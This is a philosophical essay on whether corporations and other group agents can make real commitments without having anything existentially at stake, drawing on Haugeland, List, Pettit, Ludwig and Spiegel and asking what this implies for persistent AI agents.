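# Corporations and other group agents as precedents for commitment without existential stakes

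## The dispute over caring and commitment

A group agent is an organised collective, such as a company, court or state, that forms its own attitudes and acts on them. Group agents make promises and sign contracts, and other people hold them to both. Some philosophers say that only a being that cares, and has something of its own at stake, can really commit itself. Companies seem to be a counterexample, because people hold them to their promises and contracts even though they are not alive and, on most views, feel nothing. The question also applies to AI systems. Engineers now build systems that keep memory, goals and dealings with others over long periods, and people have begun to rely on what those systems say they will do.

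The American drug maker Merck has a long-running commitment to donate Mectizan, its version of ivermectin, to fight river blindness, a parasitic disease spread by black fly bites. By Merck's own timeline, its chief executive Roy Vagelos announced in 1987 that the company would donate the drug "as much as needed, for as long as needed". Merck (2025) reported that by November 2025 it had given more than five billion treatments to 62 countries, and that nine countries had eliminated river blindness or lymphatic filariasis, a second parasitic disease added to the programme in 1998. Robert Davis now runs the company, and the *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026) of the Mectizan Donation Program, which oversees the donations, describes Merck as still standing by the commitment.

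Merck's 1987 pledge on river blindness has no end date. In 2017 the company added up to 100 million treatments a year against lymphatic filariasis, at first through 2025 and now through 2030. The press release announcing the extension ends with the usual notice to investors that forward-looking statements rest on management's current beliefs and that results may differ. Much of what a company says about its future is only a forecast. The 1987 pledge may be a commitment instead because national health programmes plan around the tablets, or because Merck's reputation would suffer if the tablets stopped. Or the commitment may always have belonged to Vagelos and his successors, who can care whether somebody goes blind, and "Merck's promise" may be shorthand for theirs.

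### Giving a damn

John Haugeland (1945–2010), an American philosopher who wrote on artificial intelligence and Martin Heidegger, put the demand for caring especially bluntly. In a 1979 essay on natural language, which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises for students, he charged that computers "don't give a damn". In one of his examples, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran up the leg of her jeans, and she had to let them down in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest simplicity, stupidity or bashfulness. To pick the right one, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed, and Haugeland thought that only a being with a self that can be compromised knows what embarrassment is.

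In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland explained what giving a damn amounts to. Thoughts are about things. Maps and sentences are too, but they get their meaning from the people who use them. Haugeland called meaning that is not borrowed in this way original, and he said it requires a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong that depends on the things themselves. His example was science. Scientists do experiments, and their theories rule out most of the results one could imagine getting, so the results can conflict with the theories. Someone who did not mind the conflict could not be a scientist.

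Haugeland distinguished two kinds of responsibility. Ordinary responsibility is caring whether theory and observation agree. A chemist who gets an impossible reading checks the instrument, repeats the run and looks for an error in the calculation, and this usually resolves the conflict. If the conflict persists for years, the scientist needs what Haugeland, following Heidegger, called ownedness or authenticity, which means facing the possibility of having to give up the whole theory. He held that original meaning of the human kind requires some people to be capable of this, at least sometimes.

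An example in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, shows why Haugeland thought caring was necessary. Someone sees a deer far off, walks closer and sees a cow. The two sightings alone don't make the first a mistake, since the animal might have changed. The first is a mistake only for an observer who holds to the standard that deer do not turn into cows and will not drop it at the first inconvenience. Such an observer first tries to find out what went wrong. If nothing can resolve the conflict, the observer has to abandon that way of describing the world, which Haugeland called "giving up the game".

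Haugeland distinguished this peculiar sort of commitment from the sort that promises create. Marriage, debt and public office are statuses that a community confers. A whole community cannot be wrong about greetings or dance steps, because whatever everyone takes to be a proper greeting is one, but it can be wrong about deer. So the commitment that lets people be right or wrong about the world cannot be another status that the community confers. Crowell, in *Commitment*, quotes Haugeland's description of existential commitment as "no sort of obligation" and no "communal status" but a "resilient and resolute first-person stance". Its authority comes only from the stance itself. Joseph Rouse, another philosopher, objects that this authority is only apparent, and other readers think that people can take such a stance only together.

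Crowell, who builds on Haugeland and Heidegger, uses the example of a lecturer walking into a hall. The blackboard strikes her as badly placed, and as something she has to deal with, because she is trying to be a teacher and cares whether she succeeds. A colleague could hold the same post and know the same rules but not care. He would have the social standing of a teacher, but on Crowell's account the standards of good teaching would not bind him.

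Haugeland argued in the interview that a machine cannot take such a stance because people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, while a computer cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. He foresaw the reply that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is simply running a higher-priority rule, and he called it "absurd, and even vile". He thought that taking responsibility meant deciding who one is, and he was "quite confident" that computational machines could not do it. He had been more guarded in 1979, when he wrote that machines "(at present)" lacked any personality and so could not be personally involved in anything.

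Language models have since overtaken much of the 1979 essay, and Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, asks what survives. Haugeland had listed several things a reader needs besides a grammar and a dictionary, including consistent rules for interpreting what is said, common sense, and a feel for the whole situation. Lemelin concedes that current models appear to have all of them. They resolve ambiguous pronouns and follow stories, and often nobody can tell their answers from a person's. But he argues that they lack the caring that would make any of this understanding. In his view, caring changes all of a reader's abilities, so a machine's handling of text was never the same capacity as a reader's understanding. He therefore rejects the idea that a model has a human reader's abilities and lacks only a sense of self, which somebody might add later. This protects Haugeland's charge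 from any test score, but it also makes the charge untestable, because no performance could show that a system had begun to care. Whether Lemelin is right therefore has to be judged by weighing his account of what understanding is.

### Precariousness

Another group of philosophers also ties mind to having something at stake, but they look for the stakes in metabolism. Hans Jonas, who had studied under Heidegger, argued that an organism is an unusual kind of object because it continues to exist only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. A stone persists if nothing disturbs it, but a living cell that stops working soon breaks down, so its surroundings matter to it. Jonas's idea passed into the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that explains mind through the activity by which living things keep themselves going. *Living systems* traces the school's "existentialist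 attitude" to Jonas and, through him, to Heidegger, so the enactivists and Haugeland both draw on Heidegger.

The school's other source is biology. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) trace its notion of autonomy to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which holds that a cell makes the components, including its own boundary, that keep it working as a cell. Thompson (2011) argues that self-production in this bare sense is not enough. Some minimal systems build and repair a boundary but have no metabolism inside it, and they cannot adjust to their environment. Bacteria can adjust, because they register how fast the concentration of an attractant is changing and alter course as they swim. They swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less, in a sense of "better" that no designer or observer had to supply.

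Enactivists call living things precarious because they cease to exist unless they keep themselves going. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) try to make this idea exact using a glider in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The glider is a small pattern of cells that keeps re-forming as it travels. They distinguish three types of precariousness (systemic, processual and thermodynamic) according to which features of a system its definition fixes from the outset and which emerge, and so fall apart without upkeep. The distinction matters for software because a program has little of itself to maintain when an operator stores its files, pays for its power and restarts it after a crash.

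*Synthetic Linguistic Agency (2026)* makes a similar point about AI agents. Under its framework, an artificial system takes part in language as an agent only if the same continuing individual is embodied, participates in linguistic exchange and is precarious. Personal assistants that persist over time meet only the participation requirement. They have no body, and nothing that happens in a conversation affects whether they continue to exist.

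Both camps talk of stakes, but Haugeland's demand is different. A bacterium's existence is as precarious as any living thing's, yet it cannot take a stand on what it is or give up a theory. Crowell says that when one's being is at issue, the question is what it means to be the teacher or father one is trying to be, not whether one will survive as an animal. Lemelin likewise reads "death" in Haugeland's Heidegger as the collapse of a way of making sense of things. A physicist whose field turns out to rest on a mistake may live to ninety and still have lost what was at stake in Haugeland's sense.

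An agent has existential stakes if its own continued existence or identity is at risk in what it does, and this matters to it. This definition leaves open which sort of existence is meant. A company can go bankrupt, which looks a little like dying, and it can abandon the line of business that defined it, which looks a little like quitting a game. Whether either loss matters to the company, and not just to its staff and shareholders, is a further question.

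### Functionalism and three senses of commitment

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the state it is because of what it does. The belief that it is raining, for example, is whatever state rain normally causes and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads a person to fetch an umbrella. Functionalists hold that something other than neurons could fill this role, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A functional account of agency applies the idea to whole agents. A thing is an agent, whatever it is made of, if it has states that represent how things are and states that motivate it, and these together guide what it does. In a company, the reports managers rely on might serve as the representing states and the targets the board has adopted as the motivating ones. Functionalists can treat caring in the same way, as keeping watch over something, protecting it and giving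 up other things for its sake. Haugeland's followers deny that any set of such roles, however complete, amounts to caring, and much of the dispute over companies and machines is about whether they are right.

Some of it, though, comes from the word "commitment", which has at least three senses.

Strategic commitment is making one's word credible by arranging to lose something if one breaks it. A builder does this by posting a bond against late completion. An army does it by burning the bridge behind it, even though it has no obligation to the enemy.

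Normative commitment is owing something to others, who may then rightly demand it. The standard case is a promise, and philosophers disagree about why promises oblige. Liberman (2020) sets out two views. On T. M. Scanlon's view, breaking a promise is wrong because it violates expectations that the promisor raised. On the other, people have a "normative power" to create an obligation simply by communicating that they hereby do so. If Scanlon is right, Merck's obligation depends on what the health programmes expected. On the other view, Merck owed the tablets as soon as Vagelos, speaking for the company, promised them. Either way, the obligation remains when the promisor loses interest. As Crowell observes, someone who breaks a promise has broken his own law rather than given himself a new one, and the law he broke still binds him.

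Existential commitment, in Haugeland's sense, differs from a promise because nobody else can demand it or release a person from it, and it seems to lapse once the person stops caring. It can also require the person to let go of what he was committed to, as a scientist must when a theory cannot be saved. A health ministry could rely much less on a promise that the promisor might drop after honest reflection.

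### The argument from corporations

Companies are a possible counterexample to Haugeland and a precedent for AI agents. A persistent AI agent is an AI system that keeps memory, goals and dealings with others across many tasks over time.

1. Some corporations make real commitments.
2. Corporations have no existential stakes.
3. Corporations' commitments are real because of how the corporations are organised and because of external accountability, that is, the demands, lawsuits, fines and loss of reputation by which others hold them to their word.
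4. So existential stakes are not necessary for real commitment.
5. Persistent AI agents could meet the same conditions of organisation and external accountability.
6. So persistent AI agents too could be really committed.

Step 4 needs only premises 1 and 2, because a single real commitment without existential stakes shows that such stakes are not necessary. The later steps need premise 3. Without it, the corporate case would not show what supports commitment in place of stakes, and premise 5 would not specify what AI agents are supposed to share with corporations. The conclusion concerns only what is possible, and leaves open whether any existing agent meets the conditions. The philosopher Christian List has already made this comparison between AI agents and groups in detail.

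A follower of Haugeland may accept premise 1 for strategic and normative commitment but deny it for the existential kind. Step 4 would then not cover the kind that interested Haugeland. Someone else may doubt premise 2, arguing that a company has members who care and an existence it can lose. A critic of premise 3 may say that organisation and lawsuits hold a company to its word only because the people inside it can feel shame, fear losing their jobs or want to do right by the blind. If so, premise 5 is in doubt, since an AI agent may have no such people inside it.

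## What makes a group an agent

The argument from corporations assumes that a company itself, and not only the people who run it, can make a commitment. Philosophers who defend this assumption usually start from a functional account of agency and ask whether a group can satisfy it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List says that an agent must have states that work as beliefs, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on the two together. Someone who fetches tea from the kitchen because they want some and believe it is there meets all three conditions. The conditions do not include life or feeling. List thinks that animals, robots and companies can all meet them, and he treats group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence.

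List and his frequent co-author, the philosopher Philip Pettit, illustrate the conditions with a small robot that sets fallen bottles upright. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a robot whose receptors scan a table top for bottles, cups and glasses lying on their sides. When the robot detects one, it drives over, grips the object and levers it up, adjusting for its size, shape and distance. Bad lighting may mislead the robot about where a bottle is, which is a failure of belief. The robot may also correctly locate a bottle at the table's edge but knock it to the floor, which is a failure of action. Pettit does not count a sunflower as an agent, even though it dependably follows the sun, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. An agent has to keep pursuing its goal in significantly different circumstances. Pettit leaves the question of how different they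 must be to intuition, so the border between the sunflower and the robot is vague.

### Bathers and companies

Groups often act together without being agents. In Pettit's example, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can rescue the child alone, so they form a human chain into the sea and bring the child back. They have a common goal and a common plan. But suppose there had been a life raft on the beach, or the same people had been hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done then. One could only guess what plan those people would have made.

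A company has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". If a supplier fails, the purchasing department looks for another, the finance director works out the cost, and the board decides whether to raise prices. So there is a fact, though a somewhat vague one, about how the company would respond to many situations that never arise. The procedures also have to keep working when the staff change. Merck fits this description, because it has changed chief executives since 1987 and still donates the tablets.

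The American philosopher Peter French had a similar idea in 1979. He argued that every company has an "internal decision structure", made up of an organisation chart, which lays out the posts and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that a higher level ratify what a lower level has agreed, and others are basic policies that a decision has to fit. French held that when a decision goes through the proper posts and satisfies the rules, what various employees did becomes something the company did, for the company's reasons. On this view, a manager who signs a lease without the required approval has not yet made the company do anything. Pettit says that what he and List call a group's organisational structure corresponds broadly to French's internal decision structure.

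Ant colonies and beehives also respond flexibly to new nesting sites and enemies, but their members contribute more or less automatically. Pettit thinks people can form a group agent only by knowingly going along with its procedures, even if unwillingly. A worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still knows that following instructions helps the company act.

The members also need some way of settling what the group thinks. Thomas Hobbes proposed that they could appoint a spokesperson and agree to act on whatever that person said in the group's name. The spokesperson's statements would give the group its views, rather than report views it already had, because the members were ready to act on them. Pettit builds his theory of group avowals and pledges on this point. But he finds the one-person version uninteresting, since such a group may be no more than a dictator acting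 through other people. Hobbes thought a majority vote of the members would work just as well.

### The discursive dilemma

Majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself even when every member is consistent. Suppose A, B and C vote on two propositions, p and q, and on whether both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
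| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. Suppose the law makes a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant's conduct breached it (q). One of three judges accepts both claims, another accepts only p, and the third accepts only q. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on p and q separately and then apply the law, the defendant loses, because each claim has a majority.

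Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argued that the problem extends well beyond courts and called the general version the discursive dilemma. A group can face it even when it votes on connected questions at different times. In one of his examples with List, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. A majority vote may then contradict the party's earlier decisions, even if no member has changed their mind.

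One might hope to avoid the problem with a better voting rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that a large class of rules all fail. They considered any method that takes the members' judgments on connected propositions and produces a set of judgments for the group. They assumed that each member's judgments are rational in three respects and asked for the same from the group. The judgments must be complete, so that for every proposition on the agenda the group accepts either it or its negation. They must be consistent, so that it never accepts both. And they must be deductively closed, so that it accepts whatever on the agenda follows from what it has already accepted. No method can guarantee all this while also meeting three further conditions:

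- **Universal domain.** The method works for every possible combination of rational judgments that the members might hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which judgments, so nobody's count for more.
- **Systematicity.** The group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

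The theorem covers any group of two or more people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". The table above is enough to prove it for three people. Anonymity and systematicity imply that the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Two people accept p, two accept q, and two (A and C) accept that p and q are not both true, so the group must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three would be inconsistent. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected the negation. Deductive closure then requires it to accept p, which it has also rejected.

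The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. If we add members in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither, the three propositions still have equal support. With an even number of members, a tie over "p and q" is enough, since that proposition and its negation then have the same number of supporters and the group must accept both or neither. Requiring two thirds or unanimity does not help either. A group that acts only on unanimous judgments never contradicts itself, but it has no view on anything its members disagree about.

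Real groups avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. They can give up universal domain by talking until their views line up. If an odd number of members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, the supporters are all at one end, majority voting yields consistent judgments, because they always match those of the person in the middle. Groups can give up anonymity by letting certain people decide, as companies do with their directors, though shareholders may revolt. Or they can give up systematicity by voting on some propositions first and deducing the rest. A court does this when it votes on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then applies the law to determine liability.

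### The straw vote

Pettit's own proposal mixes voting with checking. He calls it a straw-vote procedure, and it has five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it comes up.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with the results of earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it, at least for the time being.
4. If it is not, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They discuss these and reject one or more of them.

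Suppose A, B and C adopt p, then adopt q, and then vote down "p and q". When they check these results, they find that all three conflict, though any two are compatible. They can now accept "p and q", which A and C reject, drop p, which A and B accept, or drop q, which B and C accept. Each option gives the group a view that two of its three members reject. If they fail to agree on one, Pettit says, they fail as a group and may have to dissolve. A larger body might give the checking, or even the final choice, to a committee.

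If the members overturn only one of the three votes, the group's views after the repair match those of one member. If they accept "p and q", for instance, the group agrees with B on everything, and a sceptic could say that B has won. An example from List and Pettit's 2002 paper, which Pettit used again in 2003, is harder to describe that way. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss. One worker doubts the guard, another doubts the danger and another cannot bear the loss, so each opposes the sacrifice. But two out of three accept each reason for it. If the company votes on the reasons and draws the conclusion, it gives up the pay rise, although no worker thinks it should and none holds all the views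 on which it acted.

Three people in a workshop would probably notice this and reopen one of the questions, as the straw vote allows. The example shows only that a group can reach such a decision, and Pettit calls it stylised. But he also argues that groups will sometimes overrule their members, because a body that pursues a purpose over time has to answer to its members and to outsiders for its past decisions. If it contradicts its record whenever a new majority forms, nobody can rely on it.

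The company's decision still depends entirely on what the workers think. Suppose the three workers at a second company also all oppose the sacrifice, but because they think the danger is trivial. Under the same procedure, the first company gives up the pay rise and the second keeps it, because the two groups of workers disagree about the danger. So the workers' opinions on all the issues, together with the procedure, determine a company's decision, but their opinions on the sacrifice alone do not.

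Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The group's attitudes cannot differ unless something differs in what the members contribute, but the group's view on an issue need not match the members' views on that issue. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit use the idea to hold two views that seem to conflict. They are methodological individualists, who explain the social world in terms of individuals and their properties. They also think that group agents are real and not reducible to their members' beliefs and preferences, though they don't appeal to a collective consciousness or any special social force. A group may also hold views that nobody has put to a vote. If it has adopted p and "if p then q", Pettit expects it to act as though q were true, because its members will draw that inference when they act for it.

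### Are group agents real?

Someone could accept all of this and still regard "the company believes" as shorthand for facts about people. In that case, Merck's promise would have come from people who could care about keeping it, and the corporate counterexample to Haugeland would fail.

List argues that group agency is more than a figure of speech. By intentional agency he means the capacity to act on one's own beliefs and goals, as in his three conditions, and his argument has two premises:

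1. Ascribing intentional agency to certain organised collectives is indispensable if we want to explain their behaviour.
2. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.
3. So we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are intentional agents.

Premise 1 is partly a claim about what social scientists do. Economists model a firm as an agent that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit their picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. The argument applies only to collectives whose behaviour we cannot explain without treating them as agents. It excludes pedestrians on a street, and also strikers,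 whose joint action we can explain by what each of them wants. In List's view, quarrels inside a company do not count against its agency as long as observers still need to treat it as an agent to explain what it does overall.

Premise 2 reflects a general rule that we should believe in whatever our best explanations require. We believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and List sees no reason to be stricter about firms. The justification is provisional because a better theory might explain what firms do without treating them as agents.

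Most doubts concern premise 1, since a model can be useful without being indispensable. Economists also explain what firms do by the contracts and incentives of managers, owners and workers. The discursive dilemma gives List's view some support. A supplier who wants to predict what the worker-owned company will do about the electrical danger would learn little from asking the workers whether they favour the sacrifice, and more from the company's past decisions and rules. But somebody with complete information about the workers' views and the procedure could predict the decision without treating the company as an agent. List's examples therefore support only the weaker claim that the model is indispensable for people with ordinary knowledge.

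The philosopher Kirk Ludwig thinks that individuals and their intentions are enough to explain what groups do. Michael Bratman, in a review of Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, describes the book as an attempt to bring out the continuity between cases like two people painting a house together and the actions of corporations and states. When two people paint a house, nobody supposes that the pair is a third painter. Companies look different because they outlast the people who work in them. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig explains this by what he calls status roles. A treasurer has her powers because people collectively accept that whoever holds the post has them, and she uses them by acting intentionally herself. Other people accept that what she does in the role counts as done on their behalf. On this account, Merck's donations have continued because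 new people took over the roles and went along with what their predecessors had set up.

List and Pettit could accept nearly all of this. Pettit also says that a group acts only through members who knowingly play their parts. But they would deny that explaining a group's actions by its members' roles rules out a group agent. An engineer can explain everything the bottle robot does by its motors and sensors, and the robot still meets the three conditions. On a functional account, Ludwig has described how people build a group agent.

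Ludwig's answer in the pay rise case is that none of the three workers believes the company should give up the money. They have only agreed to act as if it should, and an agreement to act as if something were true is not a belief. A functionalist will reply that the agreement does for the company what a belief does for a person if it determines what the company buys, tells its insurers and decides next. The disagreement is then about functionalism, and facts about companies will not settle it.

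Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues that there are no group agents, only individuals who synchronise their intentions, and that talk of what "Russia" or "Facebook" does is a convenient abbreviation. Her account comes from evolutionary anthropology. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who argues that early humans learned to coordinate on shared goals, such as hunting an antelope, and that larger groups later came to share norms that members follow without personal agreement. On Spiegel's account, the members must unanimously want, at least implicitly, to belong to the group. This fits a hunting party better than a company, where, as Pettit points out, some people work only because they have no acceptable alternative.

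Spiegel also attacks List and Pettit's arguments. She says that treating a group as one agent gives a shorter description but no evidence that the agent exists. She compares this to the way the laws of thermodynamics describe a gas more briefly than statistical mechanics does, though physicists can derive them from the behaviour of the particles. She suggests that AI-assisted anthropology may one day do the same for groups. The comparison does not serve her purposes well, because physicists who explained temperature by the motion of particles did not conclude that gases have no temperature. It does count against calling group agents irreducible, if that means no account in terms of individuals could ever replace talk of the group.

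Spiegel's objection to the use of the impossibility theorem is stronger. She argues that when a majority vote produces a contradiction, List and Pettit bring in a group mind to resolve it, though they could instead say that the attempt to form a group view has failed, or relax the conditions on voting. They do relax the conditions, and Pettit accepts that a group which cannot resolve its contradictions fails. By the group's mind, they mean the views that remain after the contradiction is resolved and that guide what members do in the group's name. But Spiegel is right that the theorem does not prove that any group agent exists. It shows only that if there are group agents, their views cannot in general be a tally of their members' views on each issue. Whether a given company is such an agent depends on whether its people check new decisions against old ones and act on the result, and List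 and Pettit's arguments offer little evidence about how often that happens.

Finally, Spiegel rejects List and Pettit's comparison between a group and a brain. They argue that we can understand a group without tracking its members, just as we understand a person without tracking neurons. Spiegel answers that we have independent indications of a mind in the case of the brain but not in the case of the group. The three conditions, however, require only beliefs, goals and action in the functional sense, and a company could meet them all without feeling anything. Spiegel's objection would be serious if having a mind of one's own meant having experiences.

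## How a group commits itself by its word

A company can have settled views and still have trouble getting anyone to rely on them. Pettit holds that group agents can overcome this by speaking in ways that commit them. He explains the idea first for individual people, by looking at the excuses they can offer when they don't act as they said they would.

### Two excuses

Suppose Anna tells a friend that she intends to come to his party, then stays at home. She might explain that she had misread herself and never really intended to come, or that she did intend to come but changed her mind. Pettit calls these the misleading-mind excuse and the changed-mind excuse. If the friend accepts either, Anna keeps her reputation for speaking reliably about herself.

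Someone who merely reports an attitude and then fails to act on it can offer two excuses, that she misread her own mind or that she has since changed it. The philosopher Leo Townsend, in *Groups with minds of their own making*, gives the example of a person in therapy who finds that she has unwelcome desires. She describes her own mind much as she would describe somebody else's, and she may have got it wrong. Someone who avows an attitude gives up the first excuse but keeps the second. Someone who pledges an intention gives up both.

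People give up excuses because doing so makes them easier to believe. As long as Anna can go back on what she said without losing anything, her friend has little reason to buy food for her. If she speaks in a way that leaves her without an excuse, she has more to lose by staying at home.

The bet would be reckless if people often misread their own minds. Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that they ordinarily don't have to read their minds. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the clouds and decides that it will. She knows what she believes because she has just made up her mind.

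Listeners tell an avowal from a pledge partly by convention. "I'll be there" often passes for a promise, so a speaker who wants to say less has to add that she may change her mind. The notice to investors at the end of Merck's press release works similarly. Even a pledge never gives up what Pettit, in *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, calls a practical excuse. If Anna promises to come and then breaks her leg, for example, her injury excuses her.

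### The river

Suppose waste from a paper company's mill has settled in a riverbed. The company tells the town downstream that it will clean up the river within ten years. Ten years later the riverbed is as dirty as before, and the town council wants an explanation. The excuses the company can give depend on what kind of statement it made.

| The statement was | "We misread our own intentions" | "We changed our mind" | "We were unable to do it" |
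|---|---|---|---|
| a report | open | open | open |
| an avowal | closed | open | open |
| a pledge | closed | closed | open |

If the company's statement that it would clean up the river was only a report of its intentions, the company can say that it misread its own plans and budgets. This sounds odd coming from the company itself, though it would be natural from a mill manager who had told a neighbour what head office seemed to be planning.

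Now suppose the company avowed the intention, but in the sixth year the price of dredging doubled and the board dropped the project. The company can show the council its early budgets to prove that it did intend a cleanup, and then cite the higher price as its reason for changing its mind. Pettit expects anyone who uses the changed-mind excuse to justify the change by new evidence or other considerations, and the higher price would qualify.

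If the company pledged to do the cleanup, the price is no excuse, because the company undertook to go ahead even if the cleanup became less attractive. It could still offer a practical excuse, such as that the state had refused every application for a dredging permit. If it has no such excuse, it can only apologise.

Pettit's scheme does not settle what counts as being unable to keep a commitment, and companies seldom find a cleanup strictly impossible. If a company says "We could not afford it" but went on paying dividends, it changed its mind. If it was close to insolvency, the claim may be true, but the council could then ask what had happened to the money in the first five years.

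The company could also have protected itself at the outset by making its pledge depend on what others did, which Pettit allows. It might have promised a cleanup provided that the town stopped discharging sewage. If the town had carried on, the company would have needed no excuse, because the cleanup would not have been due.

Some commitments need no announcement. Where everybody expects people and organisations to tell the truth, keep their promises and respect property, anyone who doesn't object in effect accepts that expectation. Pettit calls these virtual commitments. The mill may have had such a commitment to the riverbank's owners long before it said anything about a cleanup.

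### Speaking with authority

When the paper company's authorised spokesperson announces that the company intends to clean up the river, the announcement is at least an avowal. Pettit argues this from Hobbes's point that a spokesperson gives a group its views rather than reporting them. If the company has the intention because its spokesperson says it does, she wasn't relying on evidence about the company's mind, so she cannot later say that such evidence misled her.

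Suppose a company's officers sign a contract to repay a debt on a certain schedule. Pettit points out that discontented shareholders cannot then say that the officers misjudged what the company intended. If the officers followed the company's rules, their signatures settled what it intended. The members have good reason to honor such commitments, since otherwise nobody would lend to the company or trade with it.

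Schwengerer (2025), in *Inferential collective self-knowledge*, concludes that a group learns its own attitudes by inference, from evidence of how it formed them. If a friend says that she wants to move to Lisbon, it is odd to ask how she knows. But if Microsoft announces that it wants to buy more companies, a journalist can sensibly ask how it knows, and the company can answer that its shareholders discussed the matter and voted for it. The inference is usually so easy that outsiders question only whether the group is sincere, but it can go wrong.

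Suppose the board of the paper company votes to fund a study of the riverbed, and the press office misreads the minutes and announces a cleanup. This could not happen in a group whose only spokesperson also makes all the decisions. Pettit might reply that the announcement itself gave the company the intention, but it is hard to see how if nobody has budgeted for a cleanup and the board has never discussed one. A better reply is that the town may hold the company to the announcement anyway, provided that the press office had authority to speak for it. On this reading, a company can misread its own intentions, but its listeners won't accept that as an excuse. This claim is weaker than Pettit's, but it still means the company faces consequences if it doesn't do what it announced.

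### Keeping an intention in place

Pledging looks harder than avowing, because the company cannot know today what dredging will cost in six years or who will then sit on the board. Pettit thinks that a group can still pledge if it has enough to gain from being believed. Suppose the town will renew the mill's lease on good terms only if it is confident of a cleanup. The company says "we will clean up the river" in words that everyone understands as a pledge. If it later loses interest, it will have no excuse, and it will lose the trust of the town and of anyone else who hears about it. Because the company can foresee this when it speaks, it can be confident that the pledge will give it a reason to finish the job even if dredging becomes unattractive, and this confidence makes it reasonable to pledge.

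Pettit says only that the reward "may promise to be enough". A company that plans to close the mill in the seventh year has little future business with the town to protect, so the reward may not outweigh the cost of dredging. The intention also has to survive changes of staff. New directors did not make the pledge, but they inherit the company's need for people to trust its word, and Pettit relies on that need to make them keep the pledge.

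Pettit concludes that group agents are persons in a sense he takes from Hobbes, because they present themselves to others as agents whose word others can rely on. He doesn't mean that they have the moral status of human beings.

### Why nobody can pledge a belief or a desire

Suppose the company also says it believes there is no mercury in the riverbed. It can avow this belief, and Pettit thinks such an avowal is worth something as long as behaviour can test it. The town can check, for example, whether the company lets its own staff work in the mud without protective clothing. But the company cannot pledge to go on believing it, because that would mean pledging to ignore new samples. If they contain mercury, the company ought to change its mind, even if it would gain by keeping the belief, because that gain is not evidence about mercury.

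Desires are similar, at least if they rest on something that makes their object attractive. The company may want a clean river because it owns land on the bank and hopes to sell it to a hotel. If the tourists stop coming, its reason for the desire disappears, and no earlier pledge could have guaranteed that they would keep coming. Pettit says that a group cannot rule out changes of belief or desire because both depend on things outside its control. An intention is different because the pledge itself gives the company a reason to act on it, which is to show that it keeps its word.

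So the company can pledge to clean up the river, but not to go on wanting it clean. If caring about the river includes wanting it clean, then neither a company nor a person can pledge to care about it. On Pettit's account, a wedding vow to love somebody for life can be a pledge only if it means a vow to act lovingly. Haugeland's scientist could not pledge to hold on to a theory either, because her commitment to it requires her to give it up if it cannot be saved.

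### Commitment as a bet

In a footnote, Pettit explains that he uses "commitment" as game theorists do when they say that people who stake money on the accuracy of a statement commit themselves to it, and not in a normative sense. An avowal or a pledge is therefore a strategic commitment in which the speaker stakes their reputation.

An excuse normally protects someone from blame, but for Pettit it is an explanation that saves the speaker's reputation for reliability, which can matter even if no one blames anyone. The town could treat the company like a weather forecaster with a bad record and stop planning around what it says. So far the company has put its reputation at risk, but nothing in the account implies that it owes the town a clean river.

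Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, tries to connect the two kinds of commitment. He imagines a society called Erewhon, whose people use language only to tell one another how things are, such as whether the blackberries on the hill are ripe. They have no concept of what anyone ought to do or who deserves blame. They look after themselves and their families first, but they need to rely on others and have others rely on them. Pettit argues that they would be more or less bound to start avowing and pledging. Once these practices had spread, they would come to think of some actions as more desirable than others, and of people as responsible for choosing well or badly.

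He compares this with the story economists tell about money, in which people who barter come to accept some commodity, such as gold or tobacco, in exchange for everything else, without anyone planning it. He wants to show that creatures like us could have arrived at ethics without any mysterious ingredient, and he does not offer either story as history.

If he is right, obligation arises from a general practice of pledging, and no single pledge has to create it from nothing. The paper company is speaking to people who already have the idea of a promise, so they will think it owes them the cleanup. The story of Erewhon does not address whether they are right to think this about a company, because its characters are all individual human beings.
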